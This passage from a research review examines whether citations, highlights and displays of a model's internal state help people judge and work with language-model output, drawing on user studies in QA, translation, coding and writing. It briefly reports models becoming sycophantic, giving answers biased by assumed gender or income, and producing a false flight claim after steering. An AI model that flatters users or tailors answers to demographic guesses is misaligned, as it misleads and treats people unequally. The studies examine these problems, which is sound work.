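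1. The model gives a short answer, and ContextCite scores each sentence of the context.
2. The model merges the question and its answer into one statement, such as "The capital of France is Paris."
3. The model receives only the highest-scoring sentences, or for HotpotQA the documents around them, and has to say whether one can conclude that the statement is true.
4. The probability that the model gives to "yes" becomes the verification score.

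For comparison, the researchers also had the model judge each statement from the whole context. They measured both versions by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. If two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

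On both datasets, the AUC was substantially higher when the model received only the top-scoring sentences. Attribution therefore seems to provide some information about which answers are wrong. But the test compared these sentences only with the whole context, so part of the gain may come from the shorter input. A few sentences chosen for their similarity to the question might have worked just as well.

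The method also has two predictable weaknesses. The check approves a wrong answer if the model relied on a false sentence, because that sentence supports the answer. The check could also reject a right answer that the model drew from knowledge stored in its weights, because the top-scoring sentences may not support it.

No people took part in this test. A reader could do the third step by looking at the top-scoring sentences, but may not read them carefully or notice that they don't support the answer.

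### Citations that are correct but unfaithful

Most citations that people see are produced differently. Developers train or prompt a model to write references as part of its answer, or use a second program to look for supporting material afterward. Cohen-Wang and colleagues classify both kinds as corroborative, because researchers judge them by whether the source supports the statement. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025), in *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, point out that a model writing its own references can invent them. A program that selects sentences from the supplied text avoids this problem.

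MIRAGE, the 2024 extension of PECoRe to question answering, instead derives citations from the model's own computations, so they estimate what the model used. References that the model writes itself are just generated text and may have little to do with how it produced the answer.

A citation can therefore be right in one sense and wrong in the other. Wallat and colleagues make this distinction in the title of their paper *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. RAG is short for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and gives them to the model before it answers. The two properties can combine in four ways:

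| | The source drove the statement | The source did not drive it |
|---|---|---|
| **The source supports the statement** | Correct and faithful | Correct but unfaithful |
| **The source does not support it** | Faithful, and shows a misreading | Neither correct nor faithful |

In the earlier example of the moon's diameter, the model learned the figure in training and an article in the context happens to confirm it. If the model cited that article, the citation would be correct but unfaithful.

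This does no harm to a reader who only wants the figure. But after checking three such citations, a reader may decide that the model works from its documents and stop checking the rest of the answer, even though the fourth statement comes from outdated training data.

Some people take sources as evidence of how a model reached its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions while thinking aloud. Nine thought its responses included a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached the answer, and two of them thought so because the responses gave sources. One said, "I would think of the citation itself as an explanation".

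For someone who is only checking facts, a corroborative citation is more useful than one based on influence. MIRAGE would probably not cite the article about the moon, so the reader would have to find the supporting passage themselves.

Neither kind guarantees that the source is true. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024) presents a method for improving citations but warns against assuming that better citations make answers more factual. Even a correctly cited passage can be false, or misleading out of context, and the citation can lead readers to trust it more than they should.

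### An experiment with explanations and sources

After the think-aloud study, Kim and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Each participant answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

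For each question, participants saw one prepared response from a fictional AI system called Theta. The answer was right in half the cases, and it came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations of correctness, explanation and sources once. Participants could open the sources but were asked not to search the web themselves. They did not learn how accurate Theta was or whether their own answers were right.

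ChatGPT wrote the explanations, each a single paragraph of supporting detail. The sources came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, so they could not have influenced ChatGPT's text. Participants therefore saw links to relevant material rather than contributive attributions. The links were real, and their contents were mostly accurate.

The table shows how often participants gave the right answer. When Theta was wrong, a right answer means the participant rejected its advice. The last column gives participants' average confidence in their final answer on a scale from 1 to 7.

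| Shown with Theta's answer | Right when Theta was right | Right when Theta was wrong | Confidence when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 5.61 |

Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong, much as citations did in the invented example. Sources alone improved decisions by 6 percentage points when Theta was right and by 10 when it was wrong. When participants saw both sources and an explanation, they rejected wrong answers barely more often than when they saw neither. Commercial systems usually provide both, so they may help people less than the result for sources alone suggests.

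The best display depends partly on how often the model is right. Theta was right 50% of the time, and people reached the right answer in 52.6% of cases when they saw sources alone and 51.5% when they also saw an explanation. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, these figures would have been 69.2% and 74.2%. Adding the explanation would then have given better results overall, although people would have caught fewer of the remaining errors. Accepting every answer would have made them right more often still, in 90% of cases.

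Participants rejected fewer than a third of the wrong answers even in the best condition. The rate was low partly because the study used questions whose wrong answers often seemed more plausible than the right ones. People who know more about a subject would presumably reject more wrong answers.

Contradictions in some explanations helped people reject wrong answers. For example, one wrong response put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is just under half. Participants agreed with Theta's wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanations were consistent and 69.7% of the time when they contained a contradiction.

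The contradictions occurred naturally in the explanations for three of the twelve questions, so differences between the questions may account for part of the effect. The result still suggests that tools that automatically detect and highlight contradictions could be useful. Kim and colleagues recommend such tools, but their experiment did not test them.

### Citations that people don't open

People can't use a linked source to catch an error unless they open it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one in each of the four tasks that offered sources. Participants opened a source in about a quarter of the cases where they could.

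| | Right when Theta was right | Right when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No sources offered | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Sources offered but not opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| At least one source opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

Participants made better decisions when they opened a source, especially when Theta was wrong. But they chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Even when they opened a source, participants accepted 63% of the wrong answers. They may have opened the wrong link, missed the relevant passage or trusted the answer despite what the page contained.

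A citation can also increase trust even when nobody reads it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations. Some of those who saw citations got web pages relevant to the answer, and others got pages from earlier participants' questions.

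The system found pages to cite by searching Google for the text of the finished answer. They were corroborative citations at best, since the model generated the answer without them as input. Participants could hover over a citation number to see the page's web address.

Ding and colleagues report that people gave higher trust ratings to answers with citations than to answers without them, and that five citations did no better than one. Random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. The reported statistics imply a small effect, with the number of citations accounting for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The analysis also appears to have treated about 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave around ten, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

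Participants checked the citations for just under 10% of the answers that had any (193 of 1,976). When they checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, which was not statistically significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations.

Checking in general went along with lower trust. Ding and colleagues interpret trust as a willingness to stop monitoring, which would mean people checked because they were already suspicious. But looking at an irrelevant web address could also have made them suspicious, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

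The study didn't record whether the chatbot's answers were right, so it can't show whether the added trust was appropriate. It found that irrelevant citations can raise trust too, so a rise in trust is weak evidence that the citations are good.

### Highlighting the supporting sentences

A tool can save readers the effort of opening and searching a web page by highlighting the relevant sentences in a text they already have. Radevski and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who judged whether generated answers were correct according to a supplied text. Each person worked under three conditions, and the researchers varied their order to limit the effect of practice.

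In two conditions, a small language model had highlighted the sentences it selected as support for the answer, so the highlights were corroborative. One condition used an ordinary Llama 1B, and the other used the same model after training on examples produced by SynQA. In SynQA, a larger model writes questions and answers for chosen sentences, so the correct source of each answer is known from the start. In an automatic test on HotpotQA, the trained model had an F1 score of 78.2 out of 100 for choosing the right sentences, compared with 8.9 for the ordinary model.

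| Text shown to participants | Average time per answer | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 171.8 seconds | 84.1% |
| Highlights from the ordinary model | 163.4 seconds | 77.3% |
| Highlights from the trained model | 148.6 seconds | 86.4% |

Good highlights saved about 23 seconds per answer, or 13% of the time. Accuracy rose by only 2.3 percentage points, which is too small a gain to mean much with 12 people. Poor highlights also saved a little time, but accuracy fell by almost 7 points. Participants may have concentrated on the highlighted sentences and missed the ones that mattered.

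Radevski and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for right and wrong answers, so the highlights' effect on overreliance is unknown. They cite an earlier user study by Slobodkin and colleagues in which attribution cut the work of fact-checking by up to half and highlighting single sentences was most efficient.

*HoT* (2025) tested highlights that a model produces itself. In its method, Highlighted Chain of Thought, the model marks facts in the question and refers back to them as it reasons. These marks are part of the generated text, so they may not show what influenced the answer. Participants had up to two minutes to decide whether an answer to an arithmetic or reading question was right. The comparison group saw responses without the highlights.

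The highlights made people faster. Without them, participants took 62 seconds on average and correctly judged 79% of right answers and 72% of wrong ones. *HoT* also estimates that highlights would improve accuracy across a whole dataset of right and wrong answers. But such an estimate depends on how many answers are right, and it can rise even if people catch fewer errors.

*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) found the same difference between recognizing right answers and catching wrong ones with an older question-answering system. Groups of 75 people judged the system's answers. Showing the system's confidence improved their judgments, and showing a sentence of evidence improved them further. All the explanations helped people recognize right answers, but only some helped them detect wrong ones. A wrong answer may come with a sentence that looks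 as relevant as the evidence for a right one, which makes the wrong answer easy to accept.

### Higher confidence without better predictions

A person who understands how a model reaches its answers should be able to predict what it will do next. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested this with 28 people, who predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, both with and without seeing the model's own explanation of its first answer. These explanations were neither citations nor contributive attributions.

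Participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Their accuracy changed by between −2 and +6 percentage points, depending on how the follow-up question had been made. It rose from 76% to 82% on questions that added context to the original, but only from 36% to 40% on questions that reversed one of its assumptions. The answers were yes or no, so even with the explanation, participants did worse than random guessing on the questions with a reversed assumption. The rise in confidence was therefore mostly unjustified.

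Predicting a model's behavior is different from deciding whether to accept an answer, but the same problem can arise with attributions. A highlighted passage may make readers feel they understand an answer without helping them judge it.

People don't always like highlights. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), participants compared two ways of explaining why a system considered a product review fake. Most disliked word highlighting and complained that it didn't connect the words to any reasoning. They suggested marking fewer words and adding notes on why each one mattered. A few valued highlights for quick reading, and several wanted prose combined with selective highlighting.

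Orgad and colleagues express a similar concern about explanations for experts. A radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, which a map of influential pixels doesn't directly show. Adding prose could make attributions easier to use, but in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, a fluent paragraph made wrong answers more convincing. People's preferences are therefore a poor guide to which display will improve their decisions.

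### When a check is worth the effort

The most promising argument for showing people where an answer came from is that it can make the answer easier to check. People can often check a solution faster than they can produce one. A completed sudoku, for example, takes a minute to check and perhaps half an hour to solve. On this argument, an explanation reduces overreliance when it lets people check an answer with much less effort than doing the task themselves, and it has little effect otherwise.

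A simple calculation shows when a check pays off. Let *q* be the probability that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would detect the error, *L* the cost of accepting a wrong answer and *c* the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile if:

$$q \cdot d \cdot L > c$$

A reader may have good reason to ignore a citation if checking it takes more time than it saves. Suppose one answer in five is wrong, and accepting a wrong answer leads to 30 minutes of repairs. Accepting every answer then leads to an average of six minutes of repairs per answer, which is still better than spending ten minutes redoing each task. If a citation leads to one sentence that takes two minutes to check and reveals 80% of errors, checking saves 0.2 × 0.8 × 30 = 4.8 minutes on average, so it is worthwhile. If the citation leads to a long report that takes eight minutes to search, checking takes longer than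 the time it saves.

This argument fits much of the evidence. Kim and colleagues paid all participants the same amount, so wrong answers didn't reduce their pay. Participants spent an average of 2.11 minutes on tasks where they opened a source and 1.08 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Since checking took longer and earned them nothing extra, it isn't surprising that most people didn't click. In the think-aloud study, people checked sources in 64% of the cases where ChatGPT provided any, perhaps because a researcher was watching. Professionals whose mistakes have consequences might also check more often.

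The explanations in that experiment usually did little to make checking easier, because participants had nothing to compare them with unless they opened a source. The exception was explanations with contradictions, and people rejected the answers that came with them more often. Dividing 213 million by 430 million, for example, takes a few seconds and needs no other source. The time savings from good highlights also fit the argument, because participants already had the text and only needed to find the right place in it.

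The citations in the experiment by Ding and colleagues took little effort to check, but a web address gives little information about whether an answer is right, so both *c* and *d* in the formula were small. Random citations were a partial exception, because an irrelevant address could show that the citation was bad, even though it gave no information about the answer.

A quick check can also mislead readers. For example, a contract might set a notice period of 30 days in one clause and extend it to 90 days for large customers in another. If a tool highlights only the first clause, a reader can confirm the answer "30 days" in seconds without seeing the exception or knowing that the check missed it. The poor highlights in the study by Radevski and colleagues may have had a similar effect.

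Readers have less reason to check a better model's answers. If only one answer in 50 were wrong, the two-minute check in the earlier calculation would save only 0.48 minutes on average, and readers would be right to skip it unless errors were very serious. Attribution would then help most if it also showed which answers to check, as ContextCite's verification score is meant to do. Participants in these studies didn't see such a score, so we don't know how it would affect their decisions.

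Contributive attribution could make some claims easier to check than ordinary citations do. In the earlier example of the misread clinical trial, a reader whose corroborative tool finds no source has to search the report to learn whether the claim is false or the tool missed something. A contributive tool would show the reader the sentence the model misread, making the mistake obvious. But if the model had relied on a false sentence, the tool would show that sentence, which would seem to confirm the error.

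None of the experiments on generated answers described here gave people contributive attributions, so they can't show how often each of these outcomes would occur. Earlier research on explainable AI is a reason for caution. According to Kim and colleagues, its results are mixed, but many studies found that explanations made people more likely to rely on a system even when it was wrong, possibly because people didn't engage with the explanations closely enough. More faithful scores would not solve that problem. A useful experiment would give people the same right and wrong answers with either contributive or corroborative highlights, and count separately how many right answers they accept and wrong ones they reject.

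## Does it improve translation, coding and writing done together?

Translators, programmers and writers who work with a language model have to turn its output into finished work, whereas a reader with a factual question only has to decide whether to accept the answer. Information about the model could improve the finished work, save time, reduce effort or give people a stronger sense of control, and it could do any one of these without the others. In the experiments described here, people mostly saw which parts of the output were suspect or what the model's internal state was. They did not see which inputs drove the output, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether input attribution helps.

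### Highlighting suspect words in a translation

The most thorough test comes from translation. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, had professional translators post-edit English texts that NLLB 3.3B, an open translation model, had translated into Italian or Dutch. The texts were biomedical abstracts and social media posts. Each translator worked with one of four displays:

- **No highlights.**
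- **Supervised highlights** came from XCOMET-XXL, a separate model trained on translation errors that people had marked.
- **Unsupervised highlights** came from the translation model's own uncertainty. The method runs the model ten times with random parts of its network switched off and measures how much each word's log-probability varies.
- **Oracle highlights** came from people. They marked the words that at least two of three other translators had changed when they corrected the same text.

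Of the study's 42 professionals, 24 did the editing that it compares, six produced the oracle highlights, and 12 judged the quality of the results. With 24 editors, each display had only three translators per language. Because people edit at very different speeds, the researchers timed the translators in a preliminary task and assigned one fast, one average and one slow translator to each display in each language.

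None of the highlights made translators consistently faster. The researchers compared each person's speed with highlights to their speed in a later task without them. On biomedical texts, two-thirds of the translators were slower with highlights, some taking up to twice as long, but on social media posts two-thirds were faster, some up to three times as fast. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators stop to check the terminology when a medical term is highlighted, while they can fix an awkward phrase in a post quickly. The comparison is rough because the later task had only two biomedical documents.

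The result for Italian is hard to interpret. Sarti and colleagues write that highlights significantly increased editing speed. But their statistical model predicts editing time, and its coefficients for highlights in Italian are positive, which points to slower editing.

Italian translators edited more with highlights, changing 12% to 16% of the text, compared with 5% without them. Dutch translators edited less with highlights, changing 9% to 11%, compared with 14% without them. The researchers suggest that cultural differences may play a part, but the figures without highlights come from three people in each language, so individual habits could also explain the contrast.

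A translator may change a highlighted word because it is wrong or just because it is highlighted. To separate these effects, the researchers took the highlights from each display and compared them with the edits of translators who had not seen any. They measured how much more likely an edit was inside a highlight than outside it:

$$\Lambda_E = \frac{P(\text{edit} \mid \text{highlighted})}{P(\text{edit} \mid \text{not highlighted})}$$

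For the oracle highlights in Dutch, this ratio was 4.33 among translators who saw them and 2.55 among those who didn't. For random highlights it was 1.14. The oracle highlights therefore marked words that translators tended to change anyway, and seeing them concentrated more of the edits on those words. In Italian, the ratio was higher among translators who didn't see the highlights (6.00) than among those who did (4.62), because those who saw them also made more changes elsewhere.

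### Did the translations get better?

To test how thorough the translators were, the researchers planted 13 serious errors in the machine translations. One turned "no significant differences" into "significant differences", and another named the wrong enzyme. Separately, professional judges counted the major errors left in a sample of the edited text. Before editing, the sample had 55 in Italian and 39 in Dutch.

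| Highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors corrected | Major errors left, Italian | Major errors left, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44% | 19 | 24 |
| Oracle | 65% | 63% | 6 | 32 |
| Unsupervised | 100% | 60% | 42 | 18 |
| Supervised | 62% | 60% | 28 | 30 |

Sarti reports in his dissertation summary that highlights reduced critical errors by 15% to 20%. The detailed figures show that these are percentage points. With highlights, translators corrected 16 to 19 more of every 100 planted errors, so the share left uncorrected fell from 56% to between 37% and 40%, a relative reduction of about 30%.

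This result is encouraging but rests on few observations. Six translators each had 13 errors to correct, which gives 78 chances to make a correction, so the gain is 13 to 15 extra corrections per display. Three of the errors were corrupted acronyms in one document, and nobody without highlights corrected them. Without those three errors, the gain falls to between 8 and 13 percentage points.

Highlighting an error also did not guarantee that translators corrected it. The unsupervised highlights covered all 13 planted errors, yet translators left 40% of them in place. The supervised highlights covered far fewer, but translators corrected the same share. Some people corrected an acronym that was not highlighted for them, perhaps because a nearby highlight made them read the sentence more closely.

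Highlights were not consistently associated with fewer major errors. In Italian, translators with automatic highlights left more major errors than those without highlights. In Dutch, only translators with unsupervised highlights left fewer. This fits Sarti's statement that the source of the highlights made no meaningful difference to coarse measures such as overall quality and productivity. However, with three translators per display, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

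Most translators thought the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Several called them "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Sarti also mentions higher cognitive effort as a drawback. The researchers inferred this from questionnaires and from longer editing times where more text was highlighted, and did not measure it directly.

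Automatic quality scores alone would have been misleading in this experiment. XCOMET scores did not improve after the biomedical texts were post-edited, but the professional judges saw large improvements. Sarti describes a similar problem in DivEMT, an earlier study with 18 translators and six languages. Standard automatic scores in that study correlated poorly with how much time machine translation saved.

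### What this implies for highlighting the source

The QE4PE highlights mark where a translation may be wrong, and input attribution would suggest why the model wrote it that way. In the earlier example, where a German translation made "consumer" masculine, a highlight on the article would prompt the translator to check the gender. Attribution could also show that the words "scotch" and "maker" had favored the masculine form.

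The second piece of information may have little value for a translator who corrects the text by hand. The translator can already read the English sentence, and fixing the article takes the same keystrokes whatever caused the error. Knowing the cause is more useful when the translator can act on it, for example by adding a note about the consumer's gender to the prompt before the model translates another 50 pages.

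QE4PE suggests that source highlights would compete for the same limited attention, now split between two texts. More accurate scores might not help much, since translators found even highlights made by professionals of little use. But source words could explain a warning that otherwise looks arbitrary. Sarti and colleagues propose combining highlights with suggested edits for a similar purpose. Their experiment can't show whether source words would work as well.

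### Highlighting code that needs changing

A programmer checking generated code has much the same problem as a post-editor, and highlights could again direct attention to likely errors. But highlighting the tokens to which the model gave a low probability would flag some correct code, because a low probability often means only that there were several good options. If three names for a variable are equally suitable and the model gives them equal probability, none can have a probability above one-third, though any of them would be correct. These highlights would also miss errors to which the model gave a high probability.

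*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared highlighting low-probability tokens with highlighting tokens that programmers were likely to edit. Thirty employees of a large technology company corrected faulty Python code written by OpenAI's Codex. Each person did three tasks, one with each kind of highlight and one with none, and had up to ten minutes per task.

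To find the tokens likely to need editing, the researchers first had nine other programmers correct the same code, with six working on each task. They highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed. They set the cutoff for low-probability tokens so that both methods highlighted about the same amount of code.

| Average result | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
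|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 49.5 | 46.4 | 43.5 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Highlighting low-probability tokens gave programmers no benefit over plain code. When the highlights marked tokens likely to be edited, programmers were significantly faster than with low-probability highlights and added significantly fewer characters than with no highlights. They also finished about 40 seconds sooner than with no highlights, but this difference was only marginally significant. Many attempts ran close to the ten-minute limit, which probably hid part of the effect. The differences in tests passed and workload were not statistically significant.

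The successful highlights were based on other people's corrections of the same code, which few real tools would have. The study therefore shows what highlights could do if a tool could predict edits accurately. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) works toward such predictions by pairing faulty generated code with minimal repairs, then estimating how likely each line or token is to need a change.

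One of the three tasks also shows how a good highlight can mislead. The code was supposed to convert a number to base 7, but it wrongly added a zero to every result. The highlighting of tokens likely to be edited marked only that zero. Deleting it made the code pass all the tests, but the code would still have failed in one unusual case that the tests didn't cover. A programmer who followed the highlight and ran the tests would have had no reason to look for that failure.

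### Offering alternatives along with the warning

A highlight leaves programmers to work out what is wrong and how to fix it. Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025), in *HiLDe*, describe a coding assistant that also offers replacements:

1. The model writes the code and keeps a list of the other tokens it considered at each step.
2. For each alternative, the model writes the rest of the line to show what the code would look like.
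3. A second model explains the difference and rates its importance.
4. The assistant highlights tokens where the model was uncertain and the choice matters, which leaves out most variable names.
5. The programmer can pick an alternative, and the model rewrites the code that follows.

In one example, a student is writing a function that stores users' passwords. The assistant highlights the name of the function that scrambles the passwords and lists alternatives. The student chooses one that makes the passwords much harder to crack, which the assistant lists with a short explanation.

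Rewriting the later code in step 5 may change parts that the programmer wanted to keep. People in early trials found this confusing. The assistant now generates ten continuations and keeps the one most similar to the original code, which makes unwanted changes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

Eighteen people, 16 of them students, used both HiLDe and an ordinary coding assistant on security-related tasks in Python and C. They produced significantly fewer vulnerabilities with HiLDe, and caught and corrected significantly more of them. They could also better match the code to their goals. The researchers chose tasks on which the model was likely to write insecure code, so the benefit may be smaller in everyday programming.

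The comparison tested HiLDe as a whole, so it can't separate the effects of highlights, alternatives and explanations. Low-probability highlights alone had failed in the experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which suggests HiLDe's more selective highlights, its alternatives or both produced the benefit.

Neither experiment traced a doubtful token back to the prompt. *TokenScope* (2026) presents a tool that comes closer by aligning the model's uncertainty and attention with the structure of the code. A programmer can use it to explore how an early choice affected later parts of the program, although attention is only a hint about influence.

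### Showing a chatbot's picture of its user

In conversation, a person's messages affect a model's answers partly through what the model assumes about that person. A chatbot might infer from a few messages that it is talking to a teenage girl and recommend clothes accordingly, though she never mentioned her age or sex. Chen, Wu and colleagues built a display that shows users these assumptions and lets them change them (*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, 2024).

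The TalkTuner dashboard works with LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model. It shows the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status next to the chat. These estimates come from probes, simple classifiers that read a property from the model's activations. The researchers trained the probes on conversations in which language models played users with known characteristics.

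A user who sees a wrong estimate can correct it by clicking an arrow. The system then changes the activations *x* in ten of the model's layers and generates the answer again:

$$x' = x + N v$$

Here *v* is a direction that a second set of probes learned for the chosen characteristic, and *N* is the strength of the change, which the researchers set to 8. To check that this worked, they generated answers to 30 questions for each characteristic under opposite settings, such as male and female. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the settings in 93% to 100% of cases.

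The control can have surprising side effects. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model originally suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers changed the user's socioeconomic status to low, it generated the false statement that there were no direct flights, instead of just suggesting cheaper options, which the user might have wanted.

Nineteen people tried the system while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used a plain chatbot, a version that displayed the chatbot's estimates about them, and a version that also let them change those estimates. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, the estimates were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

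Nearly half the participants discovered biased behavior while using the controls. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives and got an eight-day one after lowering the socioeconomic status setting. A woman found that she got better answers after setting her gender to male, and this made her trust the chatbot less. Participants generally trusted the chatbot more when its model of them was correct.

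They also liked having the controls and rated their wish to use them 6.00 out of 7 on average. Six people said it could be uncomfortable to see how the model assessed them, particularly when it was wrong, and seven worried about privacy. Most participants were students or researchers, so other users might react differently.

Participants felt more in control and were more aware of bias, but the study didn't measure whether the itineraries or exercise plans got better. Five participants preferred the buttons to writing longer prompts, but the study didn't directly compare the buttons with a prompt such as "I am a man", which might have corrected the outfit advice just as well. The dashboard doesn't show which words led to the model's estimate, although seeing the estimate made one participant think about how they had been speaking.

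### Can people predict a chatbot's behavior better?

A chatbot's manner can also change during a long conversation, for example by becoming more flattering. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, tested a display that tracks six model traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

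For each trait, they compute a direction *v* by subtracting the average activations for responses that express the opposite trait from the average for responses that express it. The trait's score compares this direction with the activations *a* at the last token of the user's message:

$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

If *v* is (2, 0) and *a* is (3, 1), the score is 6/4, or 1.5. The display can update before the model starts to answer, because the score depends only on the conversation up to that point. In tests with artificial instructions that specified a trait's level from 1 to 10, the scores closely followed that level.

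In an experiment, 246 people each read a chatbot's instructions, predicted how it would behave, talked to it for a limited time and then evaluated its behavior. Those who saw a display did modestly better than those who saw none, by about 0.36 standard deviations. A display that updated with each message had a similarly modest advantage, about 0.32 standard deviations, over one that stayed the same.

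The displays also reduced overconfidence, whereas GPT-4's explanations of its own answers had increased it in the earlier study. Displays of internal state may therefore help users predict a model's behavior more accurately. But this experiment measured prediction and evaluation, and better predictions don't by themselves let users change that behavior.

### Who shaped the writer's goals?

A writer who gets a suggestion may want to know whether it came from their notes, an earlier paragraph or the model's training. The suggestion can also shape what the writer asks for next. A student might type every word of an essay whose main argument came from the AI.

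Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, developed CoTrace to follow influence in both directions through a conversation. It treats a goal as a desired result plus a list of requirements. For a trip to New York, the result could be a full-day itinerary, and one requirement could be a rest stop after lunch. A language model reads the conversation, identifies each requirement and judges which earlier actions by the person or the AI led to it. CoTrace then adds up the contributions:

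$$M(p, \rho, r) = \sum_{a \in A_p} \mathbf{1}[\text{role}(a) = \rho]\; I(a \rightarrow r)$$

The sum covers all actions *a* by participant *p* in a role ρ, such as proposing ideas or carrying them out, and *I* is the influence of each action on requirement *r*, as judged by a model that reads the conversation. The scores don't come from ablation, which could test only how the person's messages affect the AI, because a researcher can't rerun the person without the AI's messages.

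In 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning, the AI accounted for 11% to 26% of goal shaping. People mostly decided what to make, and the AI's share was larger for specific requirements than for overall aims. Its share was also larger in technical work than in writing and planning.

How people phrase their requests may affect this division. In simulations where language models played both the user and the assistant, the assistant created 31% of the requirements under ordinary conditions and 70% when the simulated user gave only vague directions. The number of requirements had almost no correlation with the quality of the result.

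Ten people then planned a trip with an AI and rated each side's contribution from 1 to 5, before and after seeing CoTrace's analysis. Their ratings of their own part in carrying out the work fell by 1.8 points on average. Their ratings of the AI's part in shaping goals typically changed by 1.6 points, but some people had rated it too high by CoTrace's standard and others too low, so the average fell by only 0.4 points. Nine people noticed something about the collaboration that they had missed, and one decided to write more specific prompts.

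The analysis changed people's opinions, though Kim, Mindel and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have moved their ratings toward the numbers on the screen. The study did not test whether people then wrote better prompts or produced better plans. Having more information also did not ensure that people agreed on what to do with it. When two teaching assistants used CoTrace to assess students' work with AI, one gave a student 0 and the other kept the original score of 100.

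### Control through the interface alone

Writers can also gain control without knowing which inputs influenced the model's text. *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (Arnold and Kim, 2025) proposes two interfaces that prevent the AI from revising a text on its own. In one, the writer asks for a revision and then types the assistant's reply, while the model suggests the next few words, as on a phone keyboard. The other highlights places where an edit might serve the writer's goal and shows a possible word when the writer points at a highlight.

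In their example, an editor revises the introduction to a Wikipedia article about a book. The model suggests the verbs "revolutionized", "presents" and "is" to describe the book, and the editor picks "presents" to avoid exaggeration. When the next suggestions are all words like "groundbreaking", the editor realizes that asking for an "engaging" text caused the problem and goes back to the article to find what is interesting about the book. The editor thus found the fault in the prompt without attribution scores, by seeing its effect on the suggestions before the text was finished.

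This control takes more work than accepting a complete draft. Arnold and Kim evaluated the interfaces only informally, and found them useful for small edits but not for reorganizing a text. A writer could also accept one suggestion after another without thinking. A controlled test could follow *DimSteer* (2026), in which 16 people used both style sliders and ordinary prompts. Both ran on the same model, so differences in the results would come from the interface.

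### What people saw and what improved

| What people saw | Study | What improved | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect words in the output | Sarti and colleagues | Correction of planted errors | Speed and overall quality |
| Code likely to need editing | Vasconcelos and colleagues | Speed compared with low-probability highlights; less code to add | Correctness |
| Important choices in the code, with alternatives | Anaya González and colleagues | Security of the code | Which feature helped |
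| The model's picture of the user, with controls | Chen and colleagues | Sense of control; awareness of bias | Quality of the advice |
| The model's own traits | Karny and colleagues | Prediction and evaluation of behavior | Ability to change the behavior |
| Contributions to goals in the conversation | Kim, Mindel and colleagues | Awareness of the AI's role, by participants' own account | Quality of later work |

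The finished work improved most clearly when people saw which part of the output needed attention, especially if they could also choose a replacement. Displays of the model's internal state mainly helped people understand the model and feel in control. CoTrace came closest to showing which inputs drove the output, because it linked requirements to earlier messages, but only after the work was done. None of these studies gave people input attribution scores while they worked. Researchers could test whether people who already know which word to doubt also benefit from knowing what drove it, by comparing versions of a tool like HiLDe with and without these scores.
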